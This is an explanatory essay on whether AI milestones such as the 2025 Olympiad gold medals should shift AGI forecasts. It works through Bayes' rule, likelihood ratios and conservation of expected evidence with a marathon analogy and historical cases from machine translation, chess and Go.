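# Whether evidence of AI progress can move forecasts before the capability arrives

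## Forecasts, evidence and partial success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on its arrival. AI systems keep passing tests that once seemed to require general intelligence, and people disagree about how each pass should affect the forecasts.

In July 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind and another from OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top high-school mathematicians. That score was exactly enough for a gold medal. Only Google had officially entered and had its result certified by the organisers, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025); OpenAI tried the problems on its own. One person might expect AGI sooner because of these results, while another might keep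 the same forecast because he thinks the method works only on contest mathematics.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of "transformative AI" by 2040 (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) from 25% to 40%, though by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Models from DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold in 2025, but neither solved the hardest problem. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, pointed out that neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones. Marcus and Davis saw "little reason to take on faith" that the unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem, though they did not claim that the techniques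 would fail there.

These people disagree about what the score is evidence of, though none of them disputes the score itself. Probability theory can express that disagreement fairly exactly.

### Credence, updating and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. An update is a change of credence in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false.

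Suppose Ana has entered her first marathon, in October. Her brother, who has watched a lot of club runners, gives her a 20% chance of finishing. She will run a half marathon in June. He estimates that 90% of runners who finish the marathon manage the half beforehand, as do 45% of those who don't finish.

Ana finishes the half. Her brother now divides the first figure by the second, 90 by 45, and gets 2. This is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Then he multiplies:

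new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 1:2, which is a credence of 33%. Counting runners gives the same answer. Out of 100 runners like Ana, 20 will finish the marathon, and 18 of those finish the half. Of the other 80, 36 finish the half. So 54 runners finish the half, and 18 of them, a third, go on to finish the marathon.

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence. Suppose the organisers of the half marathon had quietly driven every tired runner over the last few miles. Then 90% of the runners who eventually failed would have "finished" too, and the brother should have stayed at 20%, even though Ana's medal would look the same as if she had run the whole way.

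A result supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio divides the first probability by the second, and much of the argument over AI results is about the second. In *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, an online discussion that followed the announcement, one commenter granted that a general intelligence could solve Olympiad problems but denied that a system has to be one to solve them. He pointed to AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two specialised Google DeepMind systems that had already made progress on such problems. In effect, he was saying that a gold was quite probable even if AGI was nowhere near, so the ratio was not far above 1.

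Christiano planned to raise his credence from 25% to 40% after a clear Olympiad win. That would move his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating the win as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as Ana's half marathon. The reader whose date doesn't change is using a ratio of 1, so the two disagree less than the tone of these arguments suggests.

The ratio also depends on what a person knew beforehand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, went through the six problems in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). It concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. So a model with no new mathematical ability and a model with a modest amount of it would probably both have scored five out of six. For somebody who hadn't known that AI could do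 medium-difficulty Olympiad problems, Epoch AI added, the medal should certainly change their view. The same news can be strong evidence for one reader and weak evidence for a better-informed one without either of them making a mistake. (Epoch AI did find something of interest in the reliability of the models, which had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. But the medal itself told it little.)

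### Conservation of expected evidence

Go back to the week before Ana's half marathon. Her brother can already work out where he will stand after it. There is a 54% chance that she finishes, and then his credence goes to 33%. There is a 46% chance that she drops out. Only 10% of eventual marathon finishers drop out of the half, against 55% of the rest, so in that case his odds fall from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 22, a credence of a little over 4%. Weight each result by its chance of happening:

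0.54 × 1/3 + 0.46 × 1/23 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20

That is the 20% he started with. Under a rule called conservation of expected evidence, today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. The rule holds because Ana's chance of finishing the marathon is the chance that she finishes both races plus the chance that she finishes only the marathon. The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also calls it the law of total expectation, and stresses that it covers the size of an update as well as its direction. A small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

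Suppose instead that the half marathon is easy, and that 99% of people who go on to finish a marathon complete it, as do 95% of those who don't. If Ana finishes the half marathon, her brother's credence that she will finish the marathon rises only from 20% to just under 21%. If she drops out, it falls below 5%. He was already nearly sure she would finish the half marathon, so he learns almost nothing when she does, and almost all the information comes from the rare case where she drops out.

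The rule allows his credence to move, and before either version of the race he knows for certain that it will. But he can't plan to update it in a way that raises it on average. If he thinks he is bound to be more confident in Ana by July, he should be more confident already.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said there had been some reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast AI progress in 2025. For example, models might have become able to complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster, and the piece concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Since a big jump would have been a reason to expect AGI sooner, the lack of one had to be some reason to expect it later.

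### Full capability, partial success and transfer

Forecasters mean different things by "AGI", so this report uses "the full capability" for whatever ability a given forecast is about, such as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Newspapers tend to define AGI by what it can do. Cuthbertson (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*, describes it as general-purpose models capable of human-level intelligence. Christiano defines transformative AI by its effects on the world. Others care about how the system works internally. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), gave around 20% to a group of scenarios in which language models become transformative or even wipe out humanity, but said in the same comment that he was surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI. These views are consistent because, on his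 definition, a system without the algorithms of a general intelligence isn't AGI, whatever it can do. His figure for AGI and Christiano's for transformative AI are therefore forecasts of different things, and the same Olympiad medal could be good reason to change one but not the other.

A partial success is an AI result that falls short of the full capability but that people thought lay on the way to it. The second condition is hard to apply because people often disagreed about it well before the result came in. In the discussion under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the man making the bet said that once AI could beat people at mathematics, there would be nothing else fundamental at which people were still better. One commenter predicted that mathematics would turn out to be a narrow skill that seems to need a lot of general intelligence in humans but that a machine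 can have without the rest. Both were writing before the 2025 result, so neither formed a view to fit it.

The difference between these two is largely a belief about transfer, which is when a technique or skill developed for some tasks also works on others. Ana's stamina transfers imperfectly from 13 miles to 26, so finishing the half marathon is evidence that she can finish a full one, but not proof. In AI, either a trained model's skill or the technique used to train it might transfer. A model that proves theorems might also be good at checking a contract, with no further training. Or it might be useless with contracts, but the same training method, applied to legal material, might produce a model that is good with them.

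Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave different accounts of how they trained their Olympiad systems. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025), Luong and Lockhart of Google DeepMind reported that they had trained their model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and had given it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints on approaching Olympiad problems. OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose methods rather than narrow, task-specific ones. If that was right, its medal was better evidence of transfer than Google's, although both systems scored 35 points. At the time, outsiders had no independent evidence for OpenAI's claim. Before the contest, Epoch AI had written in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that it was an open question how far AI systems can generalise beyond what they trained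 on, and that creative solutions would be the most interesting thing to look for.

### Forecasting something that has not happened yet

Ana's brother got his 90% and 45% from watching other runners, an advantage that AI forecasters lack. Ana had never finished a marathon, but many people like her had tried, and he could count how many of them had finished a half marathon first.

On any definition under which AGI hasn't arrived, there are no past cases to show directly which results tend to come before it. Forecasters therefore can't estimate either probability in the likelihood ratio by counting how often a result, such as a computer winning a mathematics medal, was followed by AGI within fifteen years. They might instead extend a trend in test scores, compare AI with earlier technologies, or reason from a theory of what intelligence requires. This indirect evidence bears on AGI only through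 a further assumption, for instance that the trend measures the right thing, and a critic can always attack that assumption without disputing the data.

The most natural of these assumptions comes from experience with people. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a round-up of reactions, quotes David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, as saying that when he meets someone with an Olympiad gold, he immediately concludes that the person is much better at mathematics than he is. This inference is sound for people because Olympiad skill and other mathematical abilities tend to occur together in them, as everyone knows from experience. Whether they also occur together in machines is in dispute. Even among people, a medal is limited evidence of research ability. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, also quoted in the round-up, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge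 as an undergraduate with his own gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the researchers there.

The forecast still has some value despite these problems. Ana had never run a marathon before either, but her brother could still say something sensible about her first one by treating her as one of a wider group. Someone forecasting AI progress has to do the same with worse groups, and should expect other sensible people to choose different groups and get different ratios.

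### Whether forecasts move, and whether they should

People often confuse the question of whether forecasts do move before the full capability arrives with the question of whether they should. Records of what people said, and when, can answer the first question, but the second can be settled only by reasoning.

The round-up gives part of the record for forecasts of the Olympiad gold itself. The median predicted date was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024, so the forecast moved by seventeen years before the event happened. These figures don't show whether each change was the right size for that year's evidence, and a forecast of AGI might behave quite differently from a forecast of one contest. An unchanged forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster is stubborn, because someone who correctly expected every result of the past five years has had very little to update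 on.

An exchange from the week of the medals shows how easily people confuse whether others do update with whether they should. Cole Wyeth wrote that the headline result was obviously going to happen and was "not an update for anyone paying attention", which is a claim about what people should do. Garrett Baker replied that many people who had been paying attention surely were updating, and added that they likely should. That they were updating is little evidence that they should. Baker argued more convincingly that being sure something will happen eventually is different from being sure that it will happen this July and that this company will announce it. The timing could therefore still be informative, even for Wyeth.

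People hold three main positions on whether forecasts of the full capability should move before it arrives. Some say that at least some partial successes must count, because a forecaster who would change their mind only once AGI arrived is no longer responding to evidence. Others say that partial successes are weak evidence, because each one mostly shows that the task needed less general intelligence than people had thought. A third group says that the full capability may come without warning, so a few years with little visible progress would not be evidence that it was far off.

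## The argument that some partial successes must count

People who think some partial successes must count don't often explain why. One person who did was replying to Yarrow Bouchard, who argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025) that AGI was not close. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) Bouchard thought people who expected AGI soon were relying on contrived tests instead of evidence about what AI could do in the real world.

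In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked whether a score of 40% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath would suggest that AI might make real contributions to mathematical research within six or seven years. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics problems, and research mathematicians designed Tier 4, its top tier. The best AI system at the time scored 18% on that tier.

Bouchard didn't see much of a connection. AI models had done well on written tests for years without, as far as Bouchard knew, coming up with one notable new idea in any field. And a computer might solve a problem without the creativity a person would need, as with chess.

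The commenter replied that this reasoning could be used to dismiss any evidence that AIs were getting close to a task, "short of them actually performing that task". It's always possible that a technique that solves one kind of problem won't solve a harder kind. But if that is enough to dismiss every success, nobody can have evidence that progress is coming until it has happened, which the commenter called "pretty suspicious a priori".

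Abram Demski raised a related worry earlier in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen thought that general intelligence depends on coming up with one's own ideas, and that existing AI could barely do this. Demski said this felt like "god-of-the-gaps arguing". A god of the gaps is one that believers use to explain whatever science hasn't explained yet, so each discovery leaves less for it to explain. Demski feared that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do. His charge was milder than the commenter's because he was objecting to how people choose the missing ability.

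### The steps

Neither of them laid the argument out in steps. For a forecast that the full capability will arrive by 2040, the steps might be:

1. The full capability can't arrive before AI has done certain lesser things, and people will see AI do at least one of them first.
2. It isn't certain that AI will do that thing by 2040.
3. If something has to happen for a forecast to come true, and it wasn't certain to happen, then learning that it will happen should raise the credence in the forecast.
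4. So at least one possible partial success should raise the credence before the full capability arrives.

Anyone who explains away every success as it comes is denying the fourth line, and so has to reject one of the others. The second is hard to reject. AI has already done many lesser things, and nobody can learn more from the bare fact that it did them, but the second line fails only if a person is certain in advance about every step AI still has to take.

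The third line applies only to people who have a credence, and some would rather not have one. When the commenter pressed for odds, Bouchard doubted that it was meaningful to put a probability on whether AI models would prove well suited to mathematical research. That position is possible but hard to maintain. Bouchard wrote of AGI's arrival that this is "not even close to the moment", which is a fairly confident forecast. Someone who makes that forecast must think some probabilities are low, even without naming a figure.

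The rest of the third line is arithmetic.

### Steps that have to happen

Ana can't finish her marathon without passing the halfway mark. Suppose that she skipped the half marathon in June, so that on the morning of the race her brother still gives her a 20% chance of finishing. He thinks she has a 50% chance of getting to halfway. He stands at the mark, and she comes past. Write H for her finishing and E for her reaching halfway:

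P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

The left-hand side is the chance that she finishes, given that she has reached halfway. Out of 100 such races, she reaches halfway in 50 and finishes 20. All 20 finishes are among those 50, so reaching halfway doubles her chance of finishing from 20% to 40%.

Now suppose he had been 95% sure she would get to halfway. Seeing her there would raise his forecast by only one point, from 20% to 21% (0.20 / 0.95). When a step is necessary for the final outcome, the size of the update depends only on how likely the step was beforehand. Someone who barely changes their forecast after seeing such a step therefore implies that they already expected it.

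Some people say they expected a partial success all along, as Cole Wyeth did when he wrote that the Olympiad gold was obviously going to happen. That may well be true of them, but expecting a step should raise a person's forecast before the step happens. If two people would agree on Ana's chances from halfway, but one is much surer that she will get that far, that person must give her better chances at the start. Similarly, someone who says in 2025 that he always expected the gold should have already counted it in his 2022 forecast.

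If AI can do nearly all human intellectual work by 2040, it can presumably win an Olympiad gold by then, although "nearly" leaves room for exceptions. But AI won a gold in 2025, and it could have reached the broader capability by 2040 without winning one that early.

Paul Christiano gave AI only an 8% chance of winning an IMO gold by 2025, and gave transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance. If the gold had been a requirement for transformative AI by 2040, transformative AI could not have been more likely than 8%. He planned to raise his 25% to 40% if AI won the gold, so he must have had another reason to treat it as evidence. His figures are consistent if a gold by 2025 had about a 13% chance in futures where transformative AI arrives by 2040, and about a 6% chance in the others.

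Early success can also lower a forecast. Suppose Ana reaches halfway twenty minutes ahead of her plan. Getting there can only raise her brother's estimate that she will finish, but he also learns that she is running very fast. Maybe she is fitter than he thought, or maybe she will collapse at mile 20. Similarly, an AI system might pass a test early by using a shortcut that doesn't help with anything else. The pass is then evidence for the forecast, but the method is evidence against it. Most of the arguments that critics make against AI results concern such shortcuts.

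But they can't make that case about every method at once. Averaged over all the speeds at which Ana might come past, her brother's credence at halfway has to be 40%. If half of those speeds are so reckless that they leave him at 20%, the other half must take him to 60%. Likewise, a critic who gives no weight to a gold from narrow training has to give a gold from general training more weight than a gold had before anyone knew the method. This is why the fourth line of the argument refers to at least one possible success. Any given success might deserve no weight, but if the first two lines are right, at least one possible combination of date and method has to raise the credence.

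### Passing and failing the same test

A person who gives a success no weight also has to give up the matching failure. Let H be the forecast and E be AI passing some test by some date. If passing has a likelihood ratio of 1, then P(E | H) = P(E | not H). Subtract both sides from 1:

P(not E | H) = P(not E | not H)

So failing has a ratio of 1 as well. To be consistent, anyone who treats AI's failure at a test as a reason to expect AGI later must treat success at the same test as a reason to expect it sooner. This is easy to miss because a test looks important while AI is failing it and may look trivial once AI passes.

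In the comments on the post, Bouchard argued more carefully that if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against AGI being close, but that their being able to play isn't strong evidence that AGI is close. Both claims can be true because the two effects don't have to be the same size. An AGI would certainly be able to play chess, so if computers couldn't, we could almost rule out AGI arriving soon. But computers might well have mastered chess even with AGI nowhere near, so their success is much weaker evidence.

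The difference in size has a price, however. Take somebody who thinks that failing a certain test by 2030 would halve the odds of AGI by 2040. How much passing should count for depends on how likely AI was to pass anyway:

| Chance of passing if AGI isn't coming by 2040 | Chance of passing if it is | Failing multiplies the odds by | Passing multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
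| 80% | 90% | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5 | 1.06 |

Anyone who holds that failure would halve the odds and success would hardly change them has to be on the bottom row, which means they must have expected AI to pass. Bouchard's claim about chess is easy to accept now that everybody knows how chess programs work. It would have been bolder in 1950, because it would have meant expecting good chess programs whether or not AGI was near.

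The rule applies to one test at a time. Bouchard mentions many failures, including that autonomous driving remained unsolved, that computer vision had improved slowly and that business customers got little practical value from generative AI. Bouchard can consistently count the trouble with driving and ignore the mathematics scores, provided that low scores would have been equally uninformative. But having counted the trouble with driving, Bouchard would also have to count it as evidence if driverless cars started working everywhere.

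Bouchard did follow the rule on another point. Part of the case against AGI being close was that AI models had not produced new ideas, and Bouchard said that models coming up with correct new ideas on their own, in science, philosophy or economics, would be important evidence that AGI is close.

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's dialogue did the same. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made terrible decisions running a small vending-machine business, and the commenter took this as a sign that such models might lack some of the skills needed for original thinking. The commenter added that competent behaviour of this kind would be enough to accept short timelines "at 75% +". Demski applied the rule to his own side. He said that if nothing dramatic had happened by around the end of the decade, that would be at least some evidence against the current approach to AI, and it would be stronger evidence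 the more he had expected AGI by then.

### Claims about every possible success

A critic who dismisses a particular medal as evidence has to know something about it, such as how the system trained for it. Ruling out all partial successes as evidence requires knowing something about every possible one, including those of systems that nobody has built or thought of.

It's hard to find anyone who defends the second claim in those words. People usually arrive at it by dismissing results one at a time, each for a reason that sounds sensible. Benson-Tilsen came fairly close to stating it in general form. He drew what AI models can do as one blob and human knowledge as another, and said that the models seemed to have their abilities because they were using human knowledge. He argued that more growth of that sort isn't "more and more evidence" that AI will push beyond what people know, because the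 rival explanations that the early models didn't rule out predict the same growth. He added that this reasoning was unclear in his own head, and so was probably somewhat or very flawed.

That admission has consequences for the arithmetic. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory on which a certain success has a 30% chance of happening whether or not AGI is coming by 2040. He gives the other 10% to a rival theory, on which the success has a 60% chance if AGI is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Blending the two:

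if AGI is coming: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%

if it isn't: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20% = 29%

The likelihood ratio is 33 divided by 29, or about 1.14, which raises a credence of 20% to 22%. This is a small update, but to stay at exactly 20%, he would need to be completely certain of his theory or have another doubt that lowers his credence by the same amount. He might think, for example, that successful chatbots draw researchers away from the ideas AGI needs, so that each success delays it. That isn't unreasonable, but it would be a coincidence if the two doubts cancelled exactly, and an even less likely one if they kept cancelling for every new result.

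In practice, Benson-Tilsen gives successes a small weight. One commenter asked him about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the ones that score better. AlphaEvolve had found, among other things, a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would expect gains wherever there was algebra for a computer to work through, so this didn't indicate much about AGI. He said that opening up new subjects to that kind of search would "weakly indicate something". When another commenter later asked whether AI solutions to unsolved mathematics problems had changed his mind, he answered "Very little / hard to evaluate". Someone who thinks this way does update on successes, though he may be wrong about how much to update.

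Bouchard replied that the charge of overgenerality was itself too general. The response "you could say that about any evidence" would work equally well against any dismissal, including a correct one. This is a fair point, because some tests are worthless as evidence and the four-step argument doesn't identify which. It shows only that the dismissals can't all be right.

The commenter seems to have seen this, and also gave a reason specific to FrontierMath. IQ tests are built so that scores correlate with other mental abilities in people, and there was never much reason to expect the same in machines. FrontierMath's hardest problems, by contrast, were reportedly meant to resemble real research. The commenter said that a high score might still be misleading, but that you should allow for the risk that it's real as well as the risk that it's meaningless. Bouchard could have replied that the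 problems don't resemble research, and the disagreement would then have been about mathematics.

### Explanations that cost nothing

In "Theology and Falsification" (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew told a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch but see nobody. In case the gardener is invisible, they put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds. Nothing ever touches the wire, and the dogs never bark. The believer still insists that there is a gardener, one nobody can see, touch or smell. The other explorer finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

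Each of the believer's answers fits what the explorers have seen, but each time he gives up a little of his original claim and goes on talking as if he hadn't. Someone can treat AI results the same way, saying first that chess was only search, then that language was only imitation, then that Olympiad mathematics was only practice on similar problems. Each of these explanations might be correct. But if one like them is always available, producing another shows nothing about the latest result.

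The comparison with Flew's gardener isn't perfect. Nothing could show the believer that he was wrong, whereas someone who says that AGI won't arrive by 2040 will find out in 2040 at the latest. But nothing that happens before then can show that he is interpreting the evidence wrongly.

Karl Popper had a similar complaint about some psychological theories. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. A follower of Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper argued that a good theory rules out some results. A result can't support a theory that would have explained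 the opposite result equally well.

Optimists about AI can read the evidence in whatever way makes them seem right, just as easily as sceptics can. Bouchard's post complained about people who do this. If AI disappoints, for example, optimists might say that it was on course all along and that safety measures held it back. A sceptic who objects to this habit in optimists can't consistently accept it in sceptics.

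An explanation given after the fact is sometimes correct. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, as its engineers could have explained from the design. If that explanation was right, Deep Blue should have been useless for writing letters or diagnosing illnesses, and it was. Success at those tasks would have cast doubt on the explanation. An explanation of an AI success deserves some credit if people can use it to predict what the same system won't be able to do next.

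Benson-Tilsen did name something that would count. He would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians started using many new concepts from AI models in their own theories. But in the same comment he added that it wouldn't be "mindblowing" if AI could also produce such concepts without much of a step toward general intelligence. Making this hedge once is reasonable, since he might be wrong about what the test measures. But if he repeated it for each new test he named, he would be in the position of Flew's believer.

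The man who bet $500 on an Olympiad gold wanted people who disagreed with him to say so before the result came in. He thought many people had never settled on a view about whether AI could do it, so they could believe whatever they liked afterwards without feeling surprised. Once someone has written down a 10% chance, it's much harder for them to claim later that the medal was always going to happen and means nothing.

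### What a sceptic can still hold

When the commenter asked what might change Bouchard's mind, Bouchard named a partial success that would count, an AI system that behaved like a playful, curious toddler, or even a cat. Bouchard would see that as a sign of a fundamental advance and think that AGI might be coming soon. This answer fully satisfies the fourth line of the argument. The argument therefore gives no reason to call someone inconsistent if they wait for such a system and give very little weight to any mathematics test.

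The commenter objected that the question had been about creative research, not AGI. Bouchard had made the opposite objection at the start of the exchange, when the commenter answered a remark about AGI by bringing up research mathematics. Both had a point, since a playful cat might be good evidence about AGI but poor evidence about when AI will prove new theorems, and the reverse might be true of FrontierMath.

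A sceptic can also accept that a particular success counts but give it hardly any weight. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 raises a credence of 20% to just under 21%, which most people wouldn't call changing their mind. The commenter wanted a larger update, since he said that progress on FrontierMath should move Bouchard by a "non-trivial amount". The argument in steps can't justify a larger update without evidence that skill at problems like those in FrontierMath tends to come with research ability, and that evidence has to come from studying AI systems.

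The other way to resist the argument is to reject its first line. Perhaps the full capability depends on one missing idea, and AI systems will look much the same whether that idea is two years away or forty. Or perhaps the lesser abilities will appear only days before the full one, inside a company that keeps them secret. A forecaster who believes either can leave every success out of the forecast without contradicting himself, as long as he also leaves out the failures.

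## The case that partial successes say little

Most sceptics argue that AI's successes so far came from methods that won't lead to the full capability, and they can point to times when people made too much of an early success.

### First steps

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought computers might translate whole fields of writing within five years, perhaps three. Twelve years later, a committee of experts told the American government that useful machine translation was nowhere in sight, and most of the funding ended.

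In 1966 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, complained that whenever AI researchers got a computer to do something a little, they assumed that getting it to do the same thing well was just a matter of technical skill. He thought the second step was much larger than the first. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus discussed this "first-step fallacy" in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) and repeated a joke by his brother Stuart, an engineer. Stuart said that counting early AI programs as progress towards real intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

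The monkey gets closer to the moon as it climbs the tree, and a graph of its height would look encouraging, but it can't climb past the top. Monkeys would climb trees whether or not anybody was ever going to reach the moon, so the climb has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Other first steps do lead to the larger goal. The Wright brothers' first flight, in December 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and anyone who saw it and expected aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic one day was right. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski suggested that the AI of 2025 might be like the first aeroplanes. The monkey and the Wrights both got a little way off the ground, and you would have to look at how they did it to tell whose method could go much further.

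Bar-Hillel was right to warn that a first success doesn't show that the rest will follow, but it doesn't show that the rest won't, either. Bar-Hillel himself went too far in 1960, when he claimed that no program anyone could imagine would let a computer work out what "pen" means in a story about a boy who finds his toy box in one. People know that it must be a playpen, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. He was right that the methods of 1954 wouldn't be enough, but AI models now translate the story correctly. The many discussions of the story may have helped them.

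### Chess and Go

In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

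Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves, and it could not discuss poetry. Hofstadter had changed his mind a year earlier, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't. IBM retired the machine, and later AI took little from it.

Attention moved to Go, a board game with far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. A New York Times article of July 1997 suggested that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was starting to match human intelligence. An astrophysicist in the same article thought such a win might take a hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March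 2016.

AlphaGo could only play Go, but its method worked on more problems than Deep Blue's. A neural network suggests good moves, a search checks them, and the network improves by playing against itself. DeepMind used versions of this method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, and later to prove Olympiad theorems with AlphaProof. But the chatbots that drew wide attention from 2022 came mostly from different work on predicting text.

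Even at Go, the machines' skill had weaknesses that a human champion's doesn't. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo, a very strong Go program, by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. A decent human player would have noticed the plan. Pelrine had learned it from a program that researchers had built to look for weaknesses.

Deep Blue's method suited chess and not much else, and it led to little. Someone who brought their AGI forecast forward because of it, and expected AGI by 2020, was moving in the wrong direction. AlphaGo's method was more general and led to more, and people who saw it and expected neural networks to do a great deal more within ten years were right. Two famous cases aren't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they do count against treating all successes alike.

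### Skill that money can buy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. With enough practice data, or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can buy almost any level of skill for a system that is hopeless at anything new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each skill that the system masters adds this much to its score:

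generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test differs from that practice.

Suppose two people speak Norwegian equally well. One is a Swede who has lived in Oslo for ten years, and the other is a Peruvian who started learning in March. If you needed someone to learn Finnish by Christmas, you would choose the Peruvian. You couldn't make that choice from their Norwegian alone, without knowing how long each took to learn it and whether they already spoke a similar language.

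The same goes for AI test scores. If a company can buy a high score, a high score is likely whether or not its system is good at learning new things, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

A forecaster might reply that it doesn't matter how AI gets its skills, because the world will change just as much if developers can train it in every skill that earns people a living. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard argues that they can't train it in all of them, because AI learns too slowly.

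Bouchard's main example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard compared it with a hypothetical, very slow human learner who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as that person's 23 years of total playing time. Humans also keep learning. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the thousand or so people in its league played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

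Developers have made up for slow learning with more data and more computing power. Bouchard gave several reasons why this can't go on until AI can do everything:

- Companies would run out of electricity. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Bouchard wrote that scaling up language models' reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by as much again as companies already had would take five times what the world generates in a year.
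- For many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and AI couldn't yet learn from video as it learns from text.
- Most jobs keep changing, so a worker who needs thousands of examples of each new situation will always be behind.
- Language models had trained on much of what people have ever written and still, Bouchard believed, hadn't produced one new and correct idea in any academic field.

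The last of these arguments has weakened the most. Bouchard made it in November 2025, and AI systems have since solved some open mathematics problems, so anyone repeating it now has to show that the solutions contained no new idea. Ord's calculation assumes that a given amount of computing power will keep producing the same amount of skill, and a better training method would change that. The figure of 2,500 counts experience but leaves out priors, whereas Chollet's measure counts both. A person comes to StarCraft already knowing about maps, armies and bluffing, with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

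There is also some evidence that AI doesn't need as much data to learn as it uses now. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text more times, they matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen wasn't impressed, since GPT-2 was far weaker than current models. Demski replied that small budgets could explain why the researchers got no further. He used to think models of this type were bound to learn inefficiently, and on that view even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach with so little text.

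Bouchard is right that success in a field with millions of worked examples is weak evidence about fields that have hardly any. But Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. That estimate requires near-certainty that nobody will find a much more efficient way for AI to learn before then, yet Bouchard admits in the same post that nobody knows when researchers will solve such problems.

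### What a pass says about the method

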